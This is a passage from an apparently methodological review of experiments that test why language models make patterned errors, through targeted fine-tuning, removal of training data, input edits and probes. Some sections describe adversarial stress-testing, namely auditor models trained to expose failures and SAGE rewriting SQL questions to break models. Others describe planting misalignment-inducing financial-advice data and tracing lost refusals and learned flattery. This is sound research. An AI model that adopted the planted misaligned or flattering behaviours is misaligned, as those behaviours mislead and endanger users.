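A dose series can also help when two arms received unequal amounts of training. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) compared training on answers that a model had generated with and without worked solutions. The answers generated with worked solutions were shorter, so six passes over them provided 44% less training text in the subject. Four more passes raised the model's score on combining newly learned rules from 34.7% to 42.7%. The model trained on the other answers still scored 16.3 points higher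 with about the same amount of text, so the difference in the amount of text explained only part of the gap.

### Doses that are too small

If the model gets too little training to change how it handles trigonometry, the targeted and control arms will score the same whether or not the explanation is right. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes software that teaches models invented answers. The software repeats every example several times because a single exposure can't override what the model learned in pretraining.

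A small amount of training data can even make a model worse. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) adapted driving models to new cities with local camera frames. The local frames closed 75% of a gap in the stability of the models' plans, but small amounts made the plans more sensitive to disturbances in the image. Someone who tried only a small amount could have drawn the wrong conclusion about local data.

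One check is to test each arm on fresh problems from the generator that produced the targeted training set. If the targeted arm does no better than the control on these, the training didn't work, and a null result on the slice is only weak evidence against the explanation. If it does much better on these but no better on the slice, the training worked but didn't transfer. That result is more informative, although the generated problems may have been too unlike the slice.

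### Doses that are too large

Extensive fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how well models followed explicit instructions after training on other tasks. One eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning on customer support data, 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Adding new examples lowered the loss on unseen text, but repeating the old ones didn't.

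*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models could see the target data up to 64 times before overfitting. The two findings are compatible, because a model can keep improving on its target while getting worse at other things. Mixing in some of the original pretraining data reduced this forgetting.

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even on the target slice. In *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026), a model repeatedly fine-tuned on textbook answers wrote open-ended answers that overlapped much more with the reference answers. But on multiple-choice questions, every version trained for more than one pass scored 2.4 to 3.8 points lower than the original, a significant drop by McNemar's test. Formatting may have been one cause, since the models had become less likely to answer with a single letter. The score also fell by 4.1 points on machine learning, the largest subject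 in the training data, but the test had only 122 items on that subject, so the drop amounts to five questions.

Forgetting elsewhere can inflate the specificity contrast, so the experimenter has to track the slice and the other items separately at every dose. A small set of tests can be enough for this. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that losses on different abilities tended to rise and fall together, and that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and safety, led to the same choice of training settings as the full set.

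Large synthetic datasets can also be repetitive. A language model asked for 2,000 trigonometry problems may reuse a few templates, such as a ladder against a wall or a ship's bearing from a lighthouse. The tested model can then memorize the solution to each template, and its score on slice items that share those templates will rise with the dose. To detect this, the experimenter can sort the slice items by similarity to the training problems and check whether the least similar ones improve too.

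### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team can afford 32 training runs and wants to detect a 2-point effect on the slice.

1. **Gather the items first.** Scoring an extra item usually costs far less than another training run, so the team should collect as many independent slice items as it can and set some aside for a pilot.
2. **Spend six runs on the pilot.** Two runs use no targeted examples, two use a middle dose, one a low dose and one a high dose. The repeated runs give a first estimate of how often runs disagree within an arm and between arms, and so of υ² and τ². The seed noise will be very uncertain after so few runs, so the team should plan with a cautious value.
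3. **Choose the main dose.** A sensible choice is the largest dose at which scores on other items haven't clearly fallen. The team should make this choice on the pilot items, because choosing on the final test items would favor whichever dose happened to be lucky.
4. **Set the number of items.** The target standard error is 2/2.8, or 0.71 points. Allowing the items half of that variance gives m = 2τ²/0.0071², which is about 1,600 items when τ² is 0.04.
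5. **Set the number of runs.** With 1,600 items and the values above, 11 runs per arm bring the standard error to 0.70 points. That uses 22 runs.
6. **Use the last four runs at a lower dose.** They can reveal a large departure from the expected trend, though not a small one.

If the team can find only 400 slice items, the same 22 runs can reliably detect only effects of about 3.3 points or larger. The team should then either test for a larger effect or look for more items before it starts training.

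## What have experiments that trained on discovered weaknesses found?

Several research groups have searched for a model's weaknesses, trained the model on data aimed at them, and reported higher scores. Most wanted a better model or evidence that their search method was useful, so they rarely measured whether errors decreased where the pattern predicted. Their results are better evidence for claim (d), that more data of a certain kind helps, than for any explanation of the errors.

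The approach started with image models. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2023), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues looked for directions in embedding space that separate a classifier's mistakes from its successes. They found captions to match each direction, used an image generator to make matching pictures, and added those pictures to the training data.

*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) did something similar with text. The method estimates how much each weak group would gain from more data and how much performance on the rest would drop. People then work with a language model to write examples for the most promising groups. In both sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose on the weak groups and overall. Estimating the benefit first makes sense for repair, but it selects the groups expected to respond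 to more data, so the results don't show how often discovered patterns in general would respond.

In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) found that text classifiers improved more when trained on data based on descriptions of their errors than on data based only on examples of those errors. This comparison is useful because training on more examples that resemble the failures can improve a model even if nobody knows what the failures have in common.

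### Equal amounts of data, different guidance

Zeng and colleagues ran the best controlled of the later experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for MATH and DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B for DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems. EvalTree flagged skills on which a model's accuracy was significantly below 40%, nine in mathematics and five in programming.

The arms, each with 128 problems, differed in where the problems came from:

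| Arm | Source of the problems |
|---|---|
| EvalTree | New problems for the weaknesses in the skill tree |
| TextDiff | New problems for weaknesses that GPT-4o named after seeing 50 failed and 50 solved problems |
| QualEval | New problems for the lowest-scoring of 20 skills that a language model listed for the benchmark |
| Generic | New problems for a description of the whole benchmark |
| Direct sample | Existing problems from the set used to find the weaknesses |

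The TextDiff and QualEval profiles had as many weaknesses as EvalTree's, so no method could win by listing more.

After EvalTree-guided training, accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five seeds. On DS-1000 it rose from 29.2% to 36.9%. The EvalTree arm scored highest on both benchmarks, slightly above the direct sample, whose problems had the same distribution as the test set. Zeng and colleagues treat the direct sample only as a reference point, since someone collecting new training data wouldn't have such problems.

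On MATH, the EvalTree arm gained 3.7 points, 2.5 times as much as the generic arm. The generic arm must therefore have gained about 1.5 points, which leaves an advantage of about 2.2 points for aiming the data at weaknesses. Seed noise is unlikely to explain the difference, since the standard error across seeds was only 0.28 points for the EvalTree arm.

The 1,000 test items add some uncertainty. If the effect varies across items as much as in the previous section's running example, and the generic arm is as consistent as the EvalTree arm, the 95% interval for the advantage is roughly 0.8 to 3.7 points. This interval excludes zero, but the benefit could still be trivial or substantial.

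Running five seeds may also not capture the variation between generated datasets. Zeng and colleagues describe collecting 128 problems for each strategy, so all five runs in an arm probably used the same 128.

A comparison in their appendix suggests that this could matter. They built a second skill tree with a different clustering algorithm and trained on data for a weakness profile taken from it. The trained model scored 52.9% on MATH, about the same as with the first tree, but 33.4% on DS-1000, 3.5 points lower. That drop is about seven times the standard error of the difference. The second tree may have found less useful weaknesses, or its 128 problems may have been less useful examples of them.

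### How wrong were the rival profiles?

The TextDiff and QualEval arms partly serve as a wrong-pattern arm, because their profiles seem to have been less accurate than EvalTree's. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy by simulating the results of an imaginary model whose weaknesses they had chosen. In one version, the model solved 70% of ordinary MATH problems but 14% of those that needed one of the weak skills. On average, 71% of the problems matching EvalTree's descriptions belonged to a weak area, compared with 48% for TextDiff and 35% for QualEval.

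The profiles of the real Llama model also listed topics on which it was not unusually weak. TextDiff's list of ten weaknesses included matrices and determinants, although the model solved 60% of the test problems on that topic, compared with 49% overall. QualEval listed counting and combinations, where the model scored 48%, about its average.

However, the rival profiles also contained real weaknesses. TextDiff listed trigonometric equations, on which Llama solved only 11% of the test problems. A model trained on such a mixed profile could do worse than one trained on EvalTree's because some of the topics may be wrong, the descriptions may be too broad to produce useful problems, or the example problems may be poorly chosen. A cleaner test of training on the wrong pattern would use nine equally detailed skills that Llama already performs well on.

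EvalTree's problems may also have been harder than the generic ones. If so, the model may have improved because it practiced on hard problems, regardless of their topic. Training Llama on hard problems from its stronger topics would test this.

### Where on the test set did the gain occur?

The EvalTree experiment reports accuracy after training only for the whole test set, which is its main limitation as a test of an explanation. The weakness profile predicts that training will reduce errors most on problems that need the weak skills, but the overall score can rise by the same amount even if most of the improvement is on other problems.

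Suppose the weak skills cover 30% of MATH. This invented example starts from Llama's real overall score and shows three ways to reach the real final score:

| | Weak skills | Other problems | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 56.7% | 48.7% |
| Only the weak skills improve | 42.4% | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Everything improves equally | 33.7% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Only the other problems improve | 30.0% | 62.0% | 52.4% |

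The first result would be good evidence that the training reduced the flagged weaknesses. The last would mean that it didn't reduce them at all, though the data would still have been worth buying. The advantage over the generic arm is ambiguous in the same way, because it is also a difference between overall scores.

Zeng and colleagues could find out without further training by scoring the trained models separately on the two groups of problems, since they already had ways to match test problems to skills.

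Even then, the experiment would reveal little about any single weakness, because each run mixed problems for all nine mathematical weaknesses, with an average of about 14 problems each. If the trigonometry score rose, the cause might be the trigonometry problems or the other 114 or so. Testing one explanation requires an experimental arm with training data built around that one pattern.

He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*. A stronger teacher model lists the skills each problem needs and counts the ones the student model fails to apply. It then either gives more weight to existing problems that use those skills or writes new ones. They report improvements of up to 7.5% on MATH, where ordinary fine-tuning on similar data helped little. This suggests that choosing data by skill can help, but the main results are again for whole benchmarks,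 so they don't show which missing skill caused which errors.

### More data or better-aimed data?

An experiment that adds targeted examples to a training set has to show that the choice of examples matters. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* does this by comparing its method with two others that add the same number of synthetic examples. AugGPT rewords existing training examples without using the model's errors. LLMs-as-Instructors, the method from the previous section's dose comparison, uses only individual mistakes.

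The pattern-based method, called PaDA-Agent, takes 50 errors on validation data, has a language model suggest a cause for each, and sorts the suggestions into two to ten clusters. The language model then describes each cluster and writes a strategy for generating data. A second language model rejects batches that score below 7 out of 10 for quality. The validation items never enter the training data, which avoids the most direct form of leakage.

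With 1,000 real examples and 500 synthetic ones, the methods changed the small Llama model's scores by these amounts, in points, compared with fine-tuning on the real examples alone:

| Source of the synthetic examples | ARC Challenge (science questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded training examples | +1.2 | −1.6 | +21.0 | −1.0 |
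| Individual mistakes | −3.4 | −0.8 | +23.2 | +2.8 |
| Error patterns and individual mistakes | +2.0 | +2.0 | +27.0 | +3.2 |

The paper summarizes the last row as an average gain of 32%. This is the mean of four relative gains, and most of it comes from HellaSwag, where the score rose from 24.2% to 51.2%, a relative gain of 112%. The relative gains on the other three benchmarks average about 5%.

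HellaSwag also had an unusually low starting point. Each question has four possible endings, and the model fine-tuned only on real examples did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Rewording the training examples was enough to raise accuracy to 45.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding an error pattern. Some of it may have come from the model learning how to answer this kind of question.

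The patterns' own contribution is the difference between the last row and the two above it. The pattern-based method came first on all four benchmarks, which is encouraging, but several of its leads are small for tests of about 500 items, and the results don't include the spread across seeds. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, which the researchers used only with 300 training examples, rewording scored 18.8% and the pattern-based method 12.5%. Those percentages fit a test of 32 problems, of which rewording would have solved 6 and the pattern-based method 4.

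A second experiment removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the error patterns, the score on HellaSwag fell from 39.0% to 35.2%. On ARC Challenge, it fell from 52.6% to 52.3%, while leaving out the individual training mistakes lowered it by 1.8 points. The patterns therefore seem to help on HellaSwag and make no clear difference on ARC Challenge. The full method's two scores here match none of its results at the three training sizes in the main experiment, which is another reason to want repeated runs before interpreting the 3.8-point difference on HellaSwag. The comparison also depends on replacing the pattern-based examples with an equal number of others, because otherwise it would partly measure the loss of training data.

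### Training on disagreements between models

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuditDM, a method for finding errors in models that answer questions about images. AuditDM trains one such model as an "auditor", which writes a question about an image or instructions for changing the image. The auditor earns a reward when the target model's answer differs from the consensus of several other models. After this training, 91.1% of the auditor's attempts exposed a confirmed error in the target model, PaliGemma2-3B. Without the training, the same auditor model succeeded 21.4% of the time when prompted to write hard questions.

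The researchers sorted the errors into categories such as reading clocks, comparing sizes and counting. They then fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B separately for eight tasks, adding one auditor-made example for every original example, before filtering. The score on AI2D, a test of understanding diagrams, rose from 76.0% to 85.3%, slightly higher than the 28-billion-parameter version's 84.6%. Scores on the other seven tasks rose by 1.5 to 9.8 points.

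The comparison models trained only on the original examples, so the AuditDM model had up to twice as much data. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of targeting weaknesses from the benefit of having more questions and images. The AuditDM model's win over the larger model has the same problem, because the larger model didn't receive the extra data either.

An experiment with another model, Gemma3-4B, had a better control and used no human labels. Liu and colleagues collected 1.3 million images, had auditors turn them into training examples, fine-tuned the model, and repeated the process once with auditors trained on the improved model. For the control, they fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on the same images, and where an image had no question, they used one generated by the model before fine-tuning. On the seven benchmarks that use percentages, the control training raised scores by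 0.9 points on average, and training with AuditDM raised them by 5.6. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the gains were 2.0 points for the control and 7.4 for AuditDM.

This rules out that further training on those images would have done just as well. It doesn't isolate the effect of targeting the model's weaknesses, because the two arms differed in other ways. The AuditDM arm included new and edited images, and its questions were probably harder. Its answers also drew on the agreement of other models, so the target could learn from their abilities. An extra arm could test the effect of targeting by using an auditor trained to find a different model's errors. Its questions would be just as hard and its answers would come from the same kind of consensus, but they would be aimed at the wrong weaknesses. If that arm did as well, the target's own error patterns would have little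 to do with the gain.

Liu and colleagues also trained on whatever the auditors produced instead of building a dataset around a named category such as clock reading, and they report no scores by category after training. The gains therefore don't show whether any of the categories was a good explanation for the model's errors.

Some of the auditor-made data was also faulty. When the researchers checked 1,000 disagreements by hand, 81.3% were real errors by the target model. In another 11.5%, the question was ambiguous and the target's answer was acceptable, and in the remaining 7.2%, the image didn't contain the answer. On RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object, adding more of the auditor's new questions or newly generated images made the model worse, probably because the method couldn't produce reliable object positions for them. Edited images, which left the object in place, raised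 the score from 73.4 to 74.6. Someone who tried only the first two kinds of data might have blamed the choice of weaknesses rather than the labels.

Such studies rarely repeat their runs, partly because each run takes so much computing time. For Gemma3-4B, training an auditor took 29 hours on 16 high-end processors, and generating the data took another 63. A test that accounted for variation between generated datasets would have to repeat most of that work for every run.

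### Training one model on another model's failures

*Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a study of database queries, did report a separate score for the kind of input it targeted. The study starts with questions that a model translates correctly into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A program called SAGE predicts what might make the model fail and rewrites the question or the description of the database without changing the correct answer. If the model then fails, SAGE records a general description of the failure and uses it to guide later attempts.

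The researchers ran SAGE against Gemma-3 on 1,000 training questions from the benchmark BIRD and obtained 1,580 rewritten questions that Gemma-3 failed. They then fine-tuned a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on those failures:

| | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under SAGE's rewriting | 4.37% | 9.58% | 5.2 | 5% |
| Ordinary BIRD questions | 42.63% | 52.87% | 10.2 | 18% |

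The model improved more on the ordinary questions than on the rewritten ones, measured either in points or by the share of errors removed. But the relative increase in correct answers was larger on the rewritten questions, because the model started with a much lower score on them. That score more than doubled, while the score on the ordinary questions rose by about a quarter.

The first row also depends partly on the second. SAGE attacks only questions that the model answers correctly, so a model that answers more questions correctly can score higher under rewriting even if its answers are just as fragile as before. In the study's main results on BIRD, the score under rewriting equals the ordinary score multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive. If the same holds here, the share that survived rose from about 10% to 18%. If it had stayed at 10%, the score under rewriting would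 have risen only to about 5.4%. Most of the first row's gain therefore seems to reflect greater resistance to rewriting, although more than four-fifths of the correct answers still failed.

It is less clear why the model became more resistant. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to repairing specific weaknesses, but they did not train a comparison model on ordinary BIRD questions. The rewritten questions were also BIRD questions with correct queries attached, so they could teach the model the benchmark's conventions and typical queries. The 10-point gain on ordinary questions suggests that they did, and this general knowledge of BIRD might also make the model harder to confuse. The obvious control is a model trained on the same number of unaltered BIRD questions with the same settings. If the model trained on rewritten questions resisted rewriting better than this control, repairing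 specific weaknesses would explain some of the improvement.

The researchers also take the result as confirmation that Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder share flaws. Other evidence in the study supports some overlap between models, since failure descriptions collected from one model helped SAGE find more failures in others than a fixed list written by experts did. But the fine-tuning result adds little to this evidence, because BIRD examples could help Qwen2.5-Coder even if the two models failed for different reasons. It would be more informative to train a second copy of Qwen2.5-Coder on its own failures and compare the two. If the model's own failures were no more useful than another model's, the data probably wasn't correcting anything specific to Qwen2.5-Coder.

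The program that checked the rewritten questions is another source of uncertainty, since it agreed with the majority judgment of three human annotators in 89.3% of 100 cases. Some of the recorded "failures" may therefore be on questions whose meaning had changed, and training should not make a model answer those as before.

### A fall in reasoning scores with another cause

Of these studies, the clearest test of an explanation changed a training setting and left the data alone. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a procedure for turning low scores into proposed changes to the training data. They label each test item by the information it provides, the task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of answer. They then look for groups of items with low scores and for training data that matches them, and treat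 these matches as hypotheses to test by experiment.

In the first case, further pretraining on 200 billion tokens (units of text) improved a model on 15 of 16 benchmarks. Its score on the other, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, fell from 47.3% to 25.1%. One could easily conclude that the new data had weakened the model's reasoning and that the model needed more reasoning examples.

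Accuracy fell for every required form of answer, including multiple choice, where it dropped from 47.5% to 21.2%. The researchers then inspected 5,545 items with a limited set of possible answers and found that the new model began with the correct answer on 69% of them, compared with 50% for the old model. But in 63% of those cases the new model kept writing, and the scoring program rejected the result. In about 60% of the cases with extra text, that text started with a marker that opens a new web page in the pretraining data.

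This pointed to the training code. A special token marked the end of each document, but a setting excluded it from the loss, so the model never learned to produce it. Li and colleagues changed that setting and repeated the training with the same data and all other settings the same:

| | Original model | Further training | Further training with the setting corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on BIG-Bench Hard | 47.3% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
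| Correct answer comes first | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Accepted when the correct answer comes first | 99.8% | 37.3% | 99.7% |

The last two rows, which cover the 5,545 inspected items, make the result much stronger than the total score alone would, because the explanation predicts both. If the model's only failure was not stopping, correcting the setting should leave the rate of correct first answers unchanged and cause those answers to be accepted again, and that is what happened. The researchers don't report repeated seeds, but a gain of 41 points is far larger than the seed noise in almost all the experiments described earlier.

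If the team had trusted the first explanation and fine-tuned the model on reasoning problems, the model would probably have learned to stop after its answer, because each training example would have ended there. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard would then have jumped, which would have seemed to confirm that it lacked reasoning data. A matched control arm trained on general questions with properly ended answers could have exposed the mistake, because its score would have jumped by about as much.

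The second case is closer to usual targeted training. The same team found that a model was weak at math problems that combine certain operations, such as tracking several constraints while handling exceptional cases. They chose synthetic instruction examples with those combinations and kept the training recipe and the amount of instruction data fixed.

They tested the model on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year across two papers. Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts is correct. By this measure, the number of problems solved rose from 2 to 8 for 2025 (6.67% to 26.67%) and from 0 to 8 for 2026. General benchmark scores hardly changed.

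AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes Pass@128 hard to interpret at this level. A program that guessed at random 128 times would have a 12% chance of guessing the answer to any given problem, so it would "solve" three or four of the 30. The starting model did worse than random guessing, with an average accuracy per attempt of 0.05% on the 2025 problems, or about 2 correct answers in 3,840 attempts. It may often have failed to produce a usable answer.

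Uniform guessing would be unlikely to get eight problems right in both years. But a model's guesses aren't uniform, and one that has learned to end each solution with a plausible number may get several right by luck. A better measure of progress would be the share of all attempts that are correct, along with a check of the reasoning in those attempts. The most useful test of the diagnosis is a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of instruction data chosen without regard to the weak combinations, because any instruction data could teach a pretrained model to finish its solutions.

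### Which controls each study had

None of these five studies was designed to test whether a pattern in the inputs caused the errors. The experiment on BIG-Bench Hard did test a cause, but that cause was a training setting. The researchers found it by rejecting the explanation suggested by the benchmark's name, that the tasks were hard.

| Experiment | Matched control | Repeated seeds | Score on the target slice | Wrong-pattern arm |
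|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes, generic data of equal size | Five | No | Partly, two rival profiles |
| *Learning from Generalization Patterns* | Yes, two other sources of synthetic data | No spread given | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, PaliGemma2 | No, the comparison model had less data | None reported | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma3 | Partly, same images but different questions | None reported | No | No |
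| Wang and colleagues | No | None reported | Yes, rewritten questions | No |
| Li and colleagues, BIG-Bench Hard | Yes, same data with one setting changed | None reported | Yes, by form of answer | No |

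## Do other interventions give the same answer?

Fine-tuning on added data tests only claim (d). An experimenter can also intervene on the original training data, on the test items, or inside the model. These tests can give different answers about the same errors, partly because they test different claims.

| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data | The data for further training | (d) More data on the property would reduce the errors |
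| Removing or altering data | The data that the model originally learned from | (c) The training data produced the weakness |
| Editing the input | The property itself, in a test item | (b) The property makes the model fail |
| Changing the internals | The model's computation while it answers | None of the four directly, but a claim about how the failure happens inside the model |

### Removing or altering training data

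Nadkarni and colleagues tested (c) directly on two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They picked facts that the model had just learned and edited the training data it saw immediately before learning them. In one condition, they replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", with unrelated documents. This changed 0.5–4.7% of the documents. In a harsher condition, they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which changed 17.3–43.7%. They ran each condition five times.

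Removing the joint mentions lowered accuracy on the target facts, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for that kind of fact. Removing all the mentions stopped the learning completely. Even then, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

Joint mentions are therefore one cause of the learning among several. The model may also have learned a fact from earlier documents, or by combining information from separate ones. The harsher condition can't distinguish these possibilities, because removing every mention of France also removes everything else the model could have learned about France.

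When people offer (c) to explain an error pattern, they usually mean that data was missing. Missing data can't be removed, so the closer test is to add it to the original training. Nadkarni and colleagues also did this. They chose facts that the model would learn in the next stretch of training and moved documents about them into the current stretch. Accuracy on those facts rose well above the baseline but fell short of 100%, although the original model answered all of them correctly by the end of the next stretch. A shortage of such documents seems to explain part of the model's earlier errors on these facts.

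They also tested something closer to an ordinary error pattern. Some sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which profession the pronoun refers to. The researchers chose sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't. They then swapped the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions. After retraining, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical pronouns shrank in both model sizes. Swapping pronouns is a more precise intervention than removing a document because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

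The result of a removal test depends on how the experimenter finds the documents. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that a search program ranked most relevant to each exam question. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% when they searched by keywords, but only to 59.4% when they searched by embeddings. Someone who had used only embeddings would have underestimated the documents' effect.

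The researchers selected only questions that the original model had answered correctly. Repeating the same training on unchanged data produced a model that answered 89.8% of them correctly, and the larger model, retrained the same way, missed 22% of the selected questions on another benchmark. This is another form of the selection effect described in the second section. Comparing with the original model instead of a retrained one would have inflated the result.

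### When removing the suspects does nothing

In 2026, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviors that appear when OLMo 3 7B goes through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The behaviors included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Most of these are habits rather than errors, but the test follows the same logic. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an adapter on about 25,000 examples and scored each example for its likely contribution to each behavior. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with what happened when they removed the same number of examples at random.

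For most behaviors, removing the suspected examples did no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. In a separate test, the researchers deleted all the bold markup from the training examples, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

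Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced refusals, and training on coding problems alone didn't produce them. Adding the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the coding data brought refusals back. The agreement between removing and adding examples is much better evidence that they cause refusals than removal alone.

The null results could simply mean that the scoring methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee planted a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

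| How they chose the examples | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Estimated influence, from gradients | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe, a simple classifier applied to activations | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.00% |

(Activations are the numbers that a model computes while it processes text.)

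So the methods can find a cause, at least when it makes up half the dataset and is easy to recognize. Finding a few scattered examples of a subtle habit among 25,000 is harder. The evaluation also used only 100 questions per behavior, and the researchers don't report repeated seeds, so they could have missed a small advantage over random removal.

Their explanation is that most of these behaviors were already in the model, linked as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning of this kind brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced nearly all of them. Starting the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," also brought most of its behaviors closer to the fine-tuned model's. OLMo 3 had seen related assistant data in an earlier training stage, which the removals didn't affect.

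### A larger effect from removal

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026, reports a clearer success. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it is building tools of this kind into a product for model developers. The study examines OLMo 2 7B. During preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, OLMo became more likely to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

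The researchers took 150 prompts on which the model had refused before preference training and complied afterwards. From the activations for the two answers, they computed an average direction of change, ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how well they matched it, and retrained on edited versions of the dataset:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
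| Swap which answer is marked as better in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs is the cleanest test of (c) here. Many of the top pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal, so swapping them teaches the model to refuse. That could reduce the behavior even if the pairs hadn't caused it, so the 78% is partly a result about (d). The 84% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers ranked the 20 models in four ways, got a different set of four models each time, and seem to report the set that worked best.

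The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Goodfire removed data that had weakened refusals, and refusal was the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Goodfire's later *Predictive Data Debugging* reports more mixed results on other behaviors. The researchers planted examples that made a model mention goblins in about half of its answers, then found those examples and removed their effect. But they only partly reduced invented web links and flattery of people with nonsensical ideas about physics, two problems that came from real training data.

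### Editing the input

Changing only the suspected property of a test item, as Wu and colleagues did with "#", tests (b) directly. This requires no training or access to the model's weights, so outsiders can do it with a commercial model.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses paired inputs to test whether rare words cause errors in grammar. It keeps the grammatical construction the same and replaces common words with rare ones. It also measures accuracy in two ways. One compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence, and the other asks the model a yes/no question. These are some of the constructions with the largest falls on the yes/no question, with the change in accuracy from common words to the rarest:

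| Construction | Comparing probabilities (points) | Yes/no question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexives such as "herself" (one of several sets) | −10.7 | −17.9 |
| Passives (first set) | −14.7 | −15.1 |
| Verbs with the object left out | −2.7 | −14.4 |
| Sentences with "there" as the subject | +2.6 | −12.4 |

For passives, both measures support the claim that rare words cause errors. For sentences with "there", the claim looks right only on the yes/no question, and the size of the fall still varied widely between models.

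Swapping in a rarer verb may also change whether the sentence is grammatical, because not every verb has a passive. *FreqBLiMP* therefore advises against interpreting these drops purely as a loss of grammatical knowledge.

A problem's topic is harder to edit than its wording. Taking the trigonometry out of a geometry problem usually produces a different problem, and probably an easier one. Testing something narrower is more practical. For example, an experimenter could supply the one length that the solver would otherwise need trigonometry to find, or add irrelevant detail to a short problem to test the effect of the problem's length.

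Another intervention holds the suspected property fixed and changes what the right answer depends on. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) does this with 540 pairs of tasks. In some pairs, the model has to judge whether every agent can receive an object it is permitted to have. Each agent and each object has the same number of permitted matches in both versions, but a complete assignment exists in only one. A rule based only on those counts can't tell the versions apart. If a model's errors persist on such pairs, differences in the counts can't fully explain them.

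A program can also vary the property at random. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". The program picked the object being given at random from a list of eight. The model failed 42 of 45 times (93.3%) with "the keys" and 19 of 255 times (7.5%) with the other seven objects. In new random sets of sentences, it failed at least 75% of the time with "the keys", so (b) is about as well supported as it could be for this word.

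### Changing the model's internals

The wording of the input can cause an error even when the obvious explanation of what happens inside the model is wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable concept. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the word "keys" was activating an irrelevant concept of encryption that interfered with the task.

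They tested this by ablating the feature, or removing its contribution while the model ran. Accuracy on the sentences with "the keys" fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two). The encryption feature therefore indicated that the sentence contained "keys" but apparently didn't cause the failure. A more mundane possible cause is that "the keys to" often continues with "the car" or "the house", which the scoring would count as wrong.

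Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much more general predictor of errors. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. They then tried to use it to correct the errors:

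- **Steering.** Subtracting the "error direction" from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the strength and the model.
- **Selection.** They sampled 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model scored 62%, compared with 60% for a single solution and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was correct on 88% of the problems.
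- **Retrying.** Always asking the model to revise its solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the solution really was wrong raised it by 1.
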